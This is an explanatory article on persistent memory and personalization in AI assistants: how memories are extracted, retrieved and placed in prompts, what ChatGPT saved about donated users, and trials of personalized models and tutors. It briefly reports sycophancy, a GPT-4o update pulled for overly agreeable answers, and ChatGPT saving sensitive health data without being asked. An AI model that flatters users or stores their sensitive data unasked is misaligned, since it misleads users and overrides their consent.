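# Personalization and persistent memory in AI assistants

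## What does it mean for an AI assistant to remember someone?

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Personalization means changing an assistant's answers based on known or inferred information about the user. Persistent memory is information about a user that an assistant keeps after a conversation ends and can use in later ones. ChatGPT had no persistent memory when it appeared in late 2022, so each new chat began without information from earlier ones. By late 2026, an assistant may have details of the user's job, diet and travel plans at the start of a new chat, along with last week's email if the user has connected an inbox.

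"Memory" is a slightly misleading word because chatting with an assistant doesn't change the language model that writes its answers. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that developers fix in advance by training on huge amounts of text. To make the assistant appear to remember, software around the model saves notes about the user or searches old conversations, then gives the model the resulting text along with the user's next question. Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, an essay for the site Tech Policy Press, gives the technical name for this as non-parametric memory, meaning that the information is stored in external files and not in the parameters.

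### One user, three conversations

Ines, a hypothetical user who teaches chemistry in Porto, opens a new chat in March and asks for a week of dinners. She says that she is vegetarian, that her son Tomás is allergic to peanuts, and that a kitchen renovation has left her with one induction ring. The assistant suggests seven one-pot dinners. It has not used memory so far, because everything the model needs is in the conversation.

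In May, Ines opens another new chat and asks for packed-lunch ideas for Tomás's school trip. Without memory, the model receives only that sentence, so a peanut butter sandwich is a reasonable suggestion. With memory, it also receives a few lines saved in March, something like "vegetarian", "son Tomás has a peanut allergy" and "kitchen under renovation, one induction ring". It then leaves out peanuts, but it may also leave out ham, although Ines never said that Tomás was vegetarian.

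Suppose an assistant has saved that a user is vegetarian and that she has only a single cooking ring while builders work on her kitchen. The builders finish in June, but nobody corrects the note. In September she asks for a dinner menu for eight colleagues. Without memory, the assistant would give her a general menu and perhaps ask about diets. With memory, it suggests vegetarian dishes, as she wanted, but unnecessarily limits them to ones that can be cooked on a single ring.

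OpenAI uses a very similar case in *Dreaming*, its June 2026 post about a redesign of ChatGPT's memory. A user at home in California asks for take-out that is still open tonight and gets a list of 24-hour restaurants in Singapore, because an old memory from a trip still places them there. OpenAI says that in the redesigned system, a background process rewrites "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. OpenAI picked these demonstrations, so they illustrate what memory is for but don't show how often it works.

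### Context, instructions, memory and training

Ines could have got a peanut-free lunch in May in other ways, and people often describe them all as "the AI remembers me".

She could have gone back to her March chat and asked the question there, where the model could still have read about the allergy. The text a model can read when it produces an answer is its context window, and in a normal chat this includes the earlier messages of the same conversation. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the window in ChatGPT's "Thinking" mode grew in February 2026 from 196,000 tokens to 256,000, half for input and half for output. The input half holds about as much text as a full-length novel, but it can still run out. OpenAI now turns any paste of more than 10,000 characters into an attachment, partly to keep a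 single paste from filling the window. Ireri compares the window to human working memory. The comparison fits in that both are limited, though few people can hold a novel in mind word for word. Saved memories also affect an answer only if the software places them in this window.

Ines could also have written the facts down herself. Since July 2023, ChatGPT has had a "custom instructions" box where users describe themselves and how they want the assistant to respond, and Gemini has a similar box. In July 2026 OpenAI raised the limit for paying and education users from 1,500 characters to 5,000. If Ines types "my son is allergic to peanuts" into the box, the assistant takes it into account in every later chat, even with memory off. She knows exactly what the box contains because she wrote it, but she has to think in advance of what to include and remember to delete the line about the kitchen.

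Unlike both, persistent memory can build up without any effort from her, because the software picks up what she mentions in passing. It may store a single statement about her, called a saved memory, or keep a user profile, a running summary it writes from many conversations. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes custom instructions as "direct guidance" from the user, and memory as drawing on information that develops across conversations and other sources.

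Training on user conversations is separate from memory. A company uses people's chats to improve its models, which affects everyone who uses the resulting model, but this isn't a way for the assistant to recall that Ines has a son. For personal accounts, OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it does not train on content from its business and education workspaces. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes Gemini finding his license plate number in a photo. He explains that Google doesn't train directly on the photo library or the Gmail inbox, but does train on users' prompts and Gemini's replies after filtering or obscuring personal data. A person can therefore turn off memory and leave training on, or the reverse.

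The products blur these distinctions. Google says Gemini considers custom instructions, past chats and connected apps alongside the user's prompt to work out which of them might help. The user sees a single reply and can't tell which of the three shaped it unless the assistant identifies its sources.

### How memory spread, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory twice. It announced the original version in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) with everyday examples, such as a parent who mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish and later gets a birthday card idea with a jellyfish in a party hat. This version kept a list of saved memories, and it usually needed a strong cue, such as "remember that", to add to it. Two years later, OpenAI compared it to a conversation partner who writes down a few notes and forgets everything else.

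In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads a user's past conversations and condenses them for use in later chats. It also kept the list of saved memories. In June 2026 an improved version of the process replaced the list as the main memory system, and users got a summary page that they can read and correct. They can still switch back to the list.

Google followed a similar path with Gemini. Ireri dates its first memory feature to February 2025. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced a setting, on by default, that lets Gemini learn from past conversations. 9to5Google (2025) dates this to August 13 of that year and describes it as available to free and paying users in selected countries. Six months later, 9to5Google (2026) reported that the use of past chats had started with subscribers and only then reached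 free users worldwide, except in Europe. The two reports don't fully agree, so it's unclear how many free users had the feature in between.

Claude and Grok also gained memory in 2025. Their dates below come from Ireri and are less exact than those from the companies' own posts.

| Date | Assistant | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 13, 2024 | ChatGPT | Test of saved memories with a small share of free and Plus (paying) users | OpenAI |
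| Apr 29, 2024 | ChatGPT | Saved memories for all Plus users outside Europe and Korea | OpenAI |
| Sep 5, 2024 | ChatGPT | Saved memories for free users | OpenAI |
| Feb 2025 | Gemini | First memory feature | Ireri |
| Apr 10, 2025 | ChatGPT | Answers can draw on all past chats, for Plus and Pro users | OpenAI |
| Apr 2025 | Grok | Long-term memory | Ireri |
| May 8, 2025 | ChatGPT | Use of past chats reaches European subscribers, off by default | OpenAI |
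| Jun 3, 2025 | ChatGPT | A lighter version, covering recent chats, for free users | OpenAI |
| Aug 13, 2025 | Gemini | Learning from past chats, on by default, in selected countries | 9to5Google |
| Aug 2025 | Claude | Recall of past conversations | Ireri |
| Jan 14, 2026 | Gemini | Personalization from Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, off by default, for US subscribers | Woodward |
| Feb 26, 2026 | Gemini | Use of past chats for free users worldwide except Europe | 9to5Google |
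| May 5, 2026 | ChatGPT | Answers can draw on files and a connected Gmail account, for Plus and Pro users | OpenAI |
| Jun 4, 2026 | ChatGPT | Automatically updated memory, for US Plus and Pro users first | OpenAI |

OpenAI and Google treat a user's chats very differently from the rest of the user's data, and personalization based on chats is usually on by default. When OpenAI extended the use of past chats to free users in June 2025, accounts outside Europe that already had memory enabled got the upgrade automatically, while users in Europe had to agree to it first. People who had already opted out of memory stayed out. Ireri objects to this approach, arguing that people can't meaningfully consent to a feature that is already on when they get it.

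Access to data in other apps is off by default, and the user has to connect each source. As of March 2026, Google said Gemini's "Personal Intelligence" could draw on Gmail, Calendar, Drive, the user's photos, YouTube history, and saved activity from Search, Maps and Shopping. To include photos, users had to turn on face grouping and mark which face was theirs. After someone opts in, every new chat starts with personalization on.

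A story told by Woodward, a Google vice president, illustrates the appeal. He was in line at a tire shop and didn't know his minivan's tire size. Gemini found it, then suggested all-weather tires because it had found family road trips in Google Photos. It also read the license plate from a picture and identified the van's exact model from his Gmail.

The range of personal data ChatGPT can use has grown quickly over the past year or so. Subscribers could connect Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts to ordinary chats from August 2025. During 2026 OpenAI added bank accounts and medical records for users in the United States, and the Messages app on recent Macs. A "Computer History" feature, off by default, logs what a user does in selected apps and websites without taking screenshots.

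Looking something up in an inbox on request isn't persistent memory in itself. If Ines asks when her flight leaves and the assistant finds the email, it doesn't need to keep anything after it answers. The distinction is less clear when the assistant draws on the inbox for questions unrelated to email, a feature OpenAI began to offer in May 2026.

Defaults also apply within connected services. Since September 14, 2026, ChatGPT can by default use newly connected health data whenever it seems relevant, without asking each time, unless the action is sensitive, such as emailing the data to someone. OpenAI justified the change by pointing out that more than 70% of its Health users had already chosen to allow this, but those users had volunteered to connect their health data, so they are hardly typical.

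### Words for what memory does to people

OpenAI's May 2026 update made ChatGPT's default model more accurate and more personal, and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* raised the worry that both changes could increase people's reliance on it. Reliance means acting on an assistant's output or turning to it for help, and much of it is harmless. It becomes overreliance when the output is wrong or the habit does harm. Greater accuracy doesn't necessarily prevent overreliance. OpenAI reported that the new model made 52.5% fewer false claims than the previous one on high-stakes prompts in fields such as medicine and law, but Axios pointed out that people may trust the remaining errors more readily.

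Attachment is an emotional bond with the assistant, including feelings of closeness and distress at losing it. It doesn't require memory. In September 2025 OpenAI put off retiring an old ChatGPT voice after hearing from users that it was "special to some folks". Experiments are needed to test whether being remembered strengthens such bonds.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, because its answers had become overly agreeable. The company later defined sycophancy more narrowly, as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". That definition leaves out calm, polite answers that endorse a user's false belief, which are the sort to worry about in an assistant that stores the user's opinions.

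Researchers often report the results of experiments on personalization and memory as an effect size, written *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. Suppose users rate their satisfaction on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the group with memory averages 0.3 points higher. Then *d* is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2, which is conventionally considered small; 0.5 is considered medium. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that the average person in the higher group scores above about 58% of the lower group, compared with 50% if memory made no difference. For a *d* of 0.5, it is about 69%. An effect of 0.2 would be hard to notice in any one person, but ChatGPT's memory serves hundreds of millions of users, by OpenAI's count.

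## How is a memory made, stored and put to use?

A memory in ChatGPT or a similar assistant starts as a remark in a chat and ends up as a line of text that the model reads before answering a later question. In between, software extracts the fact, reconciles it with what is already stored, determines whether to use it, and puts it in the context window. Most public detail about these steps comes from research systems, people who got assistants to print their hidden instructions, and users who shared their own data.

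### Writing and updating

A language model usually does the extraction. The software gives it part of the conversation and instructions to list anything worth keeping. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) describe how their own company's memory software does this. The model receives the newest message and the one before it, ten earlier messages, and a running summary of the whole conversation. It needs this context because a message such as "no, he can't have those either" is unclear on its own. It then returns a short list of facts from the new exchange.

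Products differ in when they extract memories. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, reports that ChatGPT may do so at each turn of a conversation, while Claude does so at the end of a session. Extracting at every turn makes a fact available immediately, but it is wasteful because, as *RecMem* (2026) notes, such systems call a model even for messages that contain nothing new. More elaborate systems make even more calls. *PSD* (2026) describes one that makes separate calls to split a conversation into segments, record the setting of each, extract facts, add search cues and decide what to merge.

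In *MemReader*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that extracting memories in a single pass works poorly on rambling dialogue and unclear references, and fills the store with low-value entries. They trained a model to decide first whether a message is worth storing.

The software must then fit each new fact into the existing store. Mem0 looks up the ten most similar memories and has a model choose one of four operations: add the fact as a new memory, update an old memory with it, delete an old memory that it contradicts, or change nothing. Suppose Ines, the chemistry teacher with the half-built kitchen, mentions in June that the builders have left. The model should delete the memory "kitchen under renovation, one induction ring". If it adds a new memory instead, the store contains both statements and a later answer could draw on either. A variant of Mem0 stores facts as a network of people,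 places and things connected by relations such as "lives in". It marks an outdated connection as invalid but keeps it, so the system can still answer questions about the past.

### Choosing what the model will read

The simplest approach is to load everything stored. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude from leaked system prompts, the hidden instructions that developers put before a conversation, that the major assistants usually load a fixed set of memories at the start of each chat. This works for a few dozen short statements but not for thousands of them, or for years of old conversations, so software for larger stores has to select what to load.

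The standard method uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The software computes one for each memory in advance and one for the user's question when it arrives. It then compares the question with each memory by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction adds up the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors, so only their directions affect the result. A result of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation.

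Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which rarely mean anything individually. This invented example uses only three, for food, children and everything else. Ines asks, "What can Tomás take for lunch on his school trip?", and the question gets the embedding (3, 2, 0). The memory about his allergy has the embedding (2, 3, 0). The top of the fraction is 3×2 + 2×3 + 0×0 = 12. Both lists have length √13, so the bottom is 13, and the similarity is 12/13, or 0.92.

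| Stored memory | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Son Tomás has a peanut allergy | (2, 3, 0) | 0.92 |
| Is vegetarian | (3, 0, 0) | 0.83 |
| Kitchen under renovation, one induction ring | (1, 0, 3) | 0.26 |
| Teaches chemistry in Porto | (0, 1, 3) | 0.18 |

If the software keeps everything above 0.5, the model reads the top two memories. The allergy is essential. The vegetarian diet is Ines's, not her son's, and scores well only because it concerns food. Similarity can also miss memories that matter. A request for a weekend plan in Bangkok might score low against the allergy, although peanuts are common in Thai cooking.

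*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such a cut-off on seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, using the PersistBench questions. One set of questions tests for cross-domain leakage, in which a memory from one part of a user's life wrongly shapes an answer about another. With all memories in the prompt, the models failed 56.2% of these tests on average. In a separate set, where a good answer needed a memory, they failed to use it properly 23.3% of the time. A cut-off of 0.50 reduced leakage to 24.4% but raised failures to use helpful memories to 71.3%.

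Pulipaka and colleagues searched for questions that provoke leakage, so these rates don't indicate how often it happens in everyday use. They do show why developers of a product with a short list of memories might prefer to load them all. For larger stores, developers try to improve how memories are selected. *MemFactory* (2026), a toolkit for building memory systems, includes an optional step that re-ranks retrieved memories. *CALMem* (2026) adjusts the amount of retrieved text to the space left in the context window.

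### The prompt and the answer

Pulipaka and colleagues give a simple formal version of what happens next. Let M = {m₁, …, mₙ} be the user's memories, each a short text, and let q be the new question, or query. The prompt p is the memories followed by the query:

p = [M ∥ q]

The symbol ∥ just means joining two pieces of text. The model then produces an answer y:

y ~ f_θ(· | p)

Here f is the language model and θ is its parameters, which are the same for every user. The sign "~" means the model draws its answer from a range of possible ones, so the same prompt can give different results. In a real product, the developer's system prompt comes before all of this.

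All the personalization is in M, and this formula has no separate step to check whether a memory is relevant. The model reads the memories in the prompt along with the question, and whether they affect the answer depends on the model's training and on how the prompt is written. The layout can also matter. When Hannoon and colleagues grouped the same memories under headings such as "Health" and "Schedule", letting a model create extra headings as needed, leakage fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points and models became slightly better at using the helpful memories. Leakage still occurred in nearly half of the tests.

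### Lists, profiles, searches and trained preferences

A list of saved memories is the easiest design to understand. Each entry is a sentence that the user can read and delete, and the whole list takes up little of the context window. But the list contains only information that triggered a save, recorded as it was at the time, so entries go out of date.

A profile rewritten in the background can combine hints from many conversations, none of which would have been worth saving alone, and it can change over time. But rewriting loses information. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles that it could already solve without notes. The model wrote notes from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote its notes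 in one pass from all the solutions, it still solved every puzzle. The more capable GPT-5.5 also got worse when it managed its own notes on a similar series. It scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and fell to 68% after 400 steps.

These notes were about how to solve problems. A summary of a user's diet and job may survive revision better than a summary of abstract rules. Still, the result raises the question of whether a background process rereads the original conversations each time or mostly edits its last summary. OpenAI says ChatGPT's process draws on chat history, but doesn't say how much of the old summary each pass reuses.

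Search over past chats avoids this by keeping the original words. The software splits old conversations into passages, computes an embedding for each, and retrieves those closest to the new question. Ines could get back the exact recipe from a Tuesday in March, which a list or profile probably wouldn't contain. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping raw records was competitive with the note-writing methods they tested. Search is much worse at questions whose answer is spread across many chats, such as what she usually cooks. It also returns old statements as readily as new ones, so the model has to notice the dates. *CALMem* therefore combines search with a separate store of facts.

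A system could skip the search and load every past conversation, but AI companies charge developers for each token the model reads, and most of the loaded text would have nothing to do with the question. Chhikara and colleagues tested Mem0 on ten conversations of about 26,000 tokens each. They report that it used over 90% fewer tokens than loading the full conversation, and that its 95th-percentile response time, the time within which 95% of answers arrive, was 91% lower. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but it is unsurprising that Mem0 used fewer tokens and responded faster.

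The remaining design puts the user's preferences into a model's parameters. Developers can train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to the shared model, on one person's conversations. They could also train a reward model, which scores possible answers by how much people would like them, on one person's ratings instead of the usual ratings from many people. If Ines keeps preferring short answers with no introduction, a system like this could learn this preference without anyone putting it into words, and an adapter would take up no space in the context window. But a single user may not produce enough ratings to learn from.

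Trained-in memory is also much harder to inspect or undo. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory research, rates text stores as the strongest design for tracing where a memory came from and deleting it, and memory inside the model as the weakest. Correcting an outdated fact inside the model may take retraining, which could affect everything else the model learned. Ines can't open an adapter and remove the line about the kitchen. This difficulty may be one reason the major assistants keep user information mainly as text.

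### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed public evidence of what an assistant saves to memory. The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through the paid-study site Prolific. The users requested their ChatGPT data under the GDPR, the EU law that gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and donated it to the study. The files include the messages that ChatGPT sent to "bio", its internal tool for saving memories. The researchers recovered 2,050 memory entries from these messages, all from 65 of the 80 people. In the conversations that produced them, about one user message in eleven triggered a memory.

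The most quoted finding is that ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without being asked. The researchers searched the triggering messages for phrases such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory", and found one in only 84 cases. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later description of saved memories as relying on "strong cues" such as an instruction to remember something, unless much weaker cues also count. The search was crude, because the phrases the researchers list are English, while 30 of the 65 people chatted mainly in other languages, and it could have missed requests like "keep this in mind". But it would need to have missed more than 900 requests for users to have initiated even half of the entries, so the broad finding is probably right.

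The researchers had GPT-4o classify the entries using the GDPR's definitions. It labeled 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing "special category" data, such as health, sexual orientation and political opinions, which the law protects more strictly. Of the 65 people, 59 had at least one entry with personal data and 35 had at least one with special category data. Health was by far the most common special category.

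OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive information unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues counted 151 special-category entries in a workshop version of their study. The keyword search found only 84 requests to save anything, so at least 67 of the sensitive entries were saved without a detectable request.

The exact percentages are less certain. When two of the researchers classified 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time. The legal definition also covers any information that relates to an identifiable person, so a strict reading might include nearly everything in a named person's account. The 28% figure reflects GPT-4o's interpretation of that definition.

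The study also classed 52% of the entries as psychological, meaning that they referred to a mental state. Some are intimate, such as a note that the user "has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends" and another about a fear of failure in career decisions. Most are milder than the label suggests, because the category includes preferences, goals and knowledge, such as a note that the user didn't know what a Gantt chart was. "Desires", which cover any preference or aspiration, appeared in 781 entries (38%), and emotions in 153 (7%).

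On average, 84% of the words in a memory entry also appeared somewhere in the user's history, which included earlier memories. The overlap was 47% when entries were compared with only the message that triggered them. Dash and colleagues summarize the first figure by saying that 84% of entries were directly grounded in what users had said. Shared words are weak evidence of accuracy, since an entry can reuse a person's vocabulary and still be wrong about them.

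A better test had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings were unfair, because the judge couldn't see files the user had uploaded. Others were fair, because ChatGPT had inferred too much. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true but isn't what the user said. When the model reads a note like this months later, it looks as reliable as any other.

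The researchers also tried to reproduce ChatGPT's choices by training open models on about 87 examples from five users. Two of the researchers rated the imitation entries as very similar to the real ones in about 78% of the cases they checked. When these models extracted a memory from every message, the share containing sensitive information rose from 28% to about 32%. The same team built a tool, Attribution Shield, that rewords a question before the user sends it. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. On 36 test questions, GPT-4o judged nearly all of the reworded versions to reveal less about the user, and the researchers found that the answers were still about as useful in roughly nine cases out of ten. Rewording presumably works less well when the answer depends on the personal detail or when the user wants the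 assistant to remember it.

These findings come from a small group of volunteers, mostly in Europe and the United States and nearly three-quarters of them men. People willing to donate their chats to researchers may also care less about privacy than others, or have less to hide. The analysis covers only entries from the bio tool and leaves out the background process that ran alongside the list from April 2025. OpenAI has since made that process the main memory system, so the percentages describe a design that is being replaced for most users.

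### From the list to "dreaming"

That process, called dreaming, uses the background-profile design, so it doesn't depend on a single message triggering a save. OpenAI says the first version was never good enough to work without the saved list. It intended the version it released in June 2026 to work without that list.

OpenAI tested the change against three aims: carrying facts forward, following preferences, and staying correct as time passes. For the first, it asks questions that need a fact about the user. In one of its examples, a diver asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and the assistant has to know the camera, the housing and the flashes to recommend a part that fits. A preference test might check whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. The time-based questions have answers that change with the date, such as where to get dinner after a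 trip has ended. OpenAI reports these scores:

| What the test measures | Earlier system | June 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Preference adherence | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

NDTV's *ChatGPT Is 'Dreaming' To Cure Its Digital Amnesia* reports that ChatGPT's first memory system scored 41.5% on recall, so the 67.9% score is probably for the 2025 combination of saved memories and early dreaming.

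The improvement is large on all three, and largest for time, which was the list's most obvious weakness. But on OpenAI's own questions, the new system still missed or got wrong about one in six facts, and it failed to follow a preference more than a quarter of the time. A user who mentioned a food allergy once therefore shouldn't rely on the system to take it into account.

OpenAI designed these tests and ran them on its own product, and nobody outside the company has reported repeating them. They mostly measure whether an assistant uses a memory when it should. In nearly all of OpenAI's examples, the right answer uses a memory, so an assistant that brought up the user's diving gear in every conversation could do well. The closest thing to an exception is the instruction "don't bring up Stan again", which OpenAI lists among the preferences to follow. The PersistBench questions on leakage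 test for the opposite mistake, using a memory where it doesn't belong. Hannoon and colleagues' experiment with cut-offs shows that a system can make fewer mistakes of one kind while making more of the other.

Cost determined who got the new system and when. OpenAI says that it cut the computing needed to run dreaming for free users by about five times, which made it practical to offer it to them. It also used the savings to increase memory capacity for subscribers. (NDTV adds that ChatGPT reviews chats in "low-traffic periods", which isn't in OpenAI's post.)

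The rebuild also changed what users can check. OpenAI says the new summary page shows the highlights, and users have to ask the model for more detail. Repeating Dash and colleagues' study would require the full memory text, because a summary could leave out the kind of entries they found.

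## Does personalization give people better results?

"Better results" can mean several things. Suppose Ines asks for a lesson plan on acids, and the assistant remembers her students' age and her school's equipment. She might like the plan more than a generic one, she might finish preparing sooner, or her students might know more chemistry at the end of term, and any of these can happen without the others. Most research measures whether people like the answers, because a rating takes seconds to collect. Fewer trials measure whether people do a task better, and very few follow people long enough to see whether they end up better off.

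### Do people prefer personalized answers?

In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries rated answers from language models and described how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of them, from 52 countries, to see whether they preferred models personalized with their own data. The researchers compared four versions of Meta's open Llama models:

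- The generic model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, as Meta released it.
- The prompted model received text about the user along with each question. For some people this was only basic facts such as age, gender and employment. For others it also included a profile that GPT-4o had written from their 2023 answers and conversations. This is close to how memory works in ChatGPT and similar products.
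- The pooled model had extra training, called fine-tuning, on everyone's 2023 ratings together.
- The individual model had the same kind of training, plus ten "soft tokens" for each user. These are lists of numbers that training adjusts to fit one person's ratings, and the software places them before that person's question.

Fine-tuning used pairs of answers to the same question, where y₁ is the answer the person preferred and y₂ is the other one. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

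L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))])

π(y) is the probability that the tuned model gives to an answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives to it. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the tuned model moves from the original. L shrinks when the tuned model makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For the individual model, the researchers calculated L once with the user's own soft tokens and once with a generic set, then trained on a weighted average of the two.

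Each participant did four rounds, one on a topic of their choice, one on their values, one on something controversial, and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote an opening message, saw four anonymous answers side by side, and picked a favorite. Then they talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and named the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription to each.

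| Model | Picked as best first answer | Rating compared with generic | Weekly price compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | | |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

If people had picked at random, they would have chosen each model 25% of the time. People clearly liked the fine-tuned models, but most of the gain came from training on everyone's ratings. Fitting the model to the individual added about 1.5 rating points, and the difference in rankings after the full conversations was not statistically significant.

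More surprisingly, putting user information in the prompt did worse than no personalization. This doesn't show that ChatGPT's memory makes its answers worse, because the researchers used small models and did not optimize the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better in the leading products. The type of information also seems to matter. Prompts with only basic facts got an average rating of 52, prompts with the written profile got 59, and the individual model got 65. Kirk and colleagues pooled the prompted versions because they considered the differences minimal, but the seven-point gap between them is larger than the individual model's lead over the generic one.

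Answer length also explains part of the ranking. The prompted model's first answers averaged 262 characters, against 306 for the generic model and 355 for the fine-tuned ones. Each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being picked by about 1.6. After the researchers adjusted for length, the prompted model's disadvantage in people's choices was no longer statistically significant, and the individual model's lead shrank but remained.

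Trials that switch only the memory on or off have found little benefit. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The model could read earlier chats for a randomly chosen group, but this made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. In *Tailored to you*, a five-day trial of relationship advice, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) likewise found that memory didn't change ratings of usefulness or competence. Both trials used short chats on assigned topics, though, where an assistant may have little use for earlier conversations. Someone who discusses the same kitchen renovation over ten chats has more to gain from memory.

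### Why a higher rating is weak evidence

Ines would rate her lesson plan before teaching the lesson, so her rating can only reflect how good the plan looks, not whether the experiment works in class.

People also give higher ratings to longer answers and to answers that agree with them, and they easily mistake agreement for quality. In the *PRISM-X* data, the trait that best predicted a high rating was specificity, meaning concrete and tailored content instead of platitudes. That is somewhat encouraging, though a specific answer can still be wrong.

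People don't rate very consistently. When the same participants scored and ranked the same four conversations, their top-scored model was also their top-ranked one only 69% of the time. The model they spoke to first, or wrote most to, was their stated favorite even less often, in about 30–39% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

People's first impressions of a model can also fade. In the four-week trial, models that Kirk and colleagues had adjusted to act warm and friendly started out 11 points more engaging than cold, formal ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. A one-off test would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warmer models a month later.

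Many developers test personalization with a language model playing the user instead of real people. Kirk and colleagues evaluated this method by having GPT-4o imitate each of their participants. GPT-4o got the overall order of the four models right when it held its own conversations, but it identified a given participant's favorite only 32% of the time. It also ranked the model it saw first as the best in 45% of rounds. Simulated users are therefore a poor way to test a product meant to suit individuals.

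### Do tutors that adapt to the student teach better?

Learning is easier to study, because an exam score doesn't depend on whether the student enjoyed the tutoring. But a trial that compares an AI tutor with a textbook tests AI tutoring in general. To test personalization, both groups need the same tutor, adapted to individual students in only one group.

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, came close to this design in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools in 2025. All students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which held back answers until a student had made a real effort. Half, chosen at random, got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

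The algorithm kept a running estimate of each student's starting level, learning speed and ceiling. The estimate is a sort of persistent memory that records what the student can do instead of what they like. The algorithm based its first estimate on a survey and the student's results in earlier parts of the course. After each problem, a language model estimated how many serious attempts the student had made and how productive their questions to the chatbot had been, and the algorithm used this to update its own estimate. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems and gave the student the first problem from the one with the best predicted result.

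Students took the final exam on paper, without devices. Among the 770 students in the analysis, the adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, which puts its average student above about 56% of the fixed-order group. The standard error was 0.067, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.28. The gain was 0.215 among beginners and close to zero (0.008) among students who already knew some Python.

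Students in the adaptive group spent longer on problems and made more attempts, but didn't complete more of them. In the researchers' analysis, this extra effort accounted for nearly all of the gain. They couldn't randomly assign effort, so this explanation is less certain than the exam result. They also convert the gain into six to nine months of schooling by dividing it by what students in strong school systems typically learn in a year. A single Python exam is weak support for that conversion, and the gain of 0.15 is a more accurate summary.

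*TutorLLM* (2025) describes a two-week study of a tutor that tracked undergraduates' knowledge and recommended material to them. Students spent 36% more time with it than others spent with general-purpose chatbots, but their academic performance didn't improve by a statistically significant amount.

Personalizing the explanations has worked less well than personalizing the difficulty. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 US adults to write equations for problems about fences. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct answer and another also saw a standard explanation. When people in a third group made a mistake, they saw the standard explanation plus two or three sentences about their error, written on the spot by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The trial found no evidence that these sentences improved scores on a test given right afterwards.

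That trial had only about 100 people per group, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in Taipei. Participants who got the personal explanation also got the standard one, so the personal one may have been redundant. Participants who got any kind of explanation rated the feedback as 0.45 standard deviations more helpful than those who saw only the answer, but their test scores weren't reliably higher.

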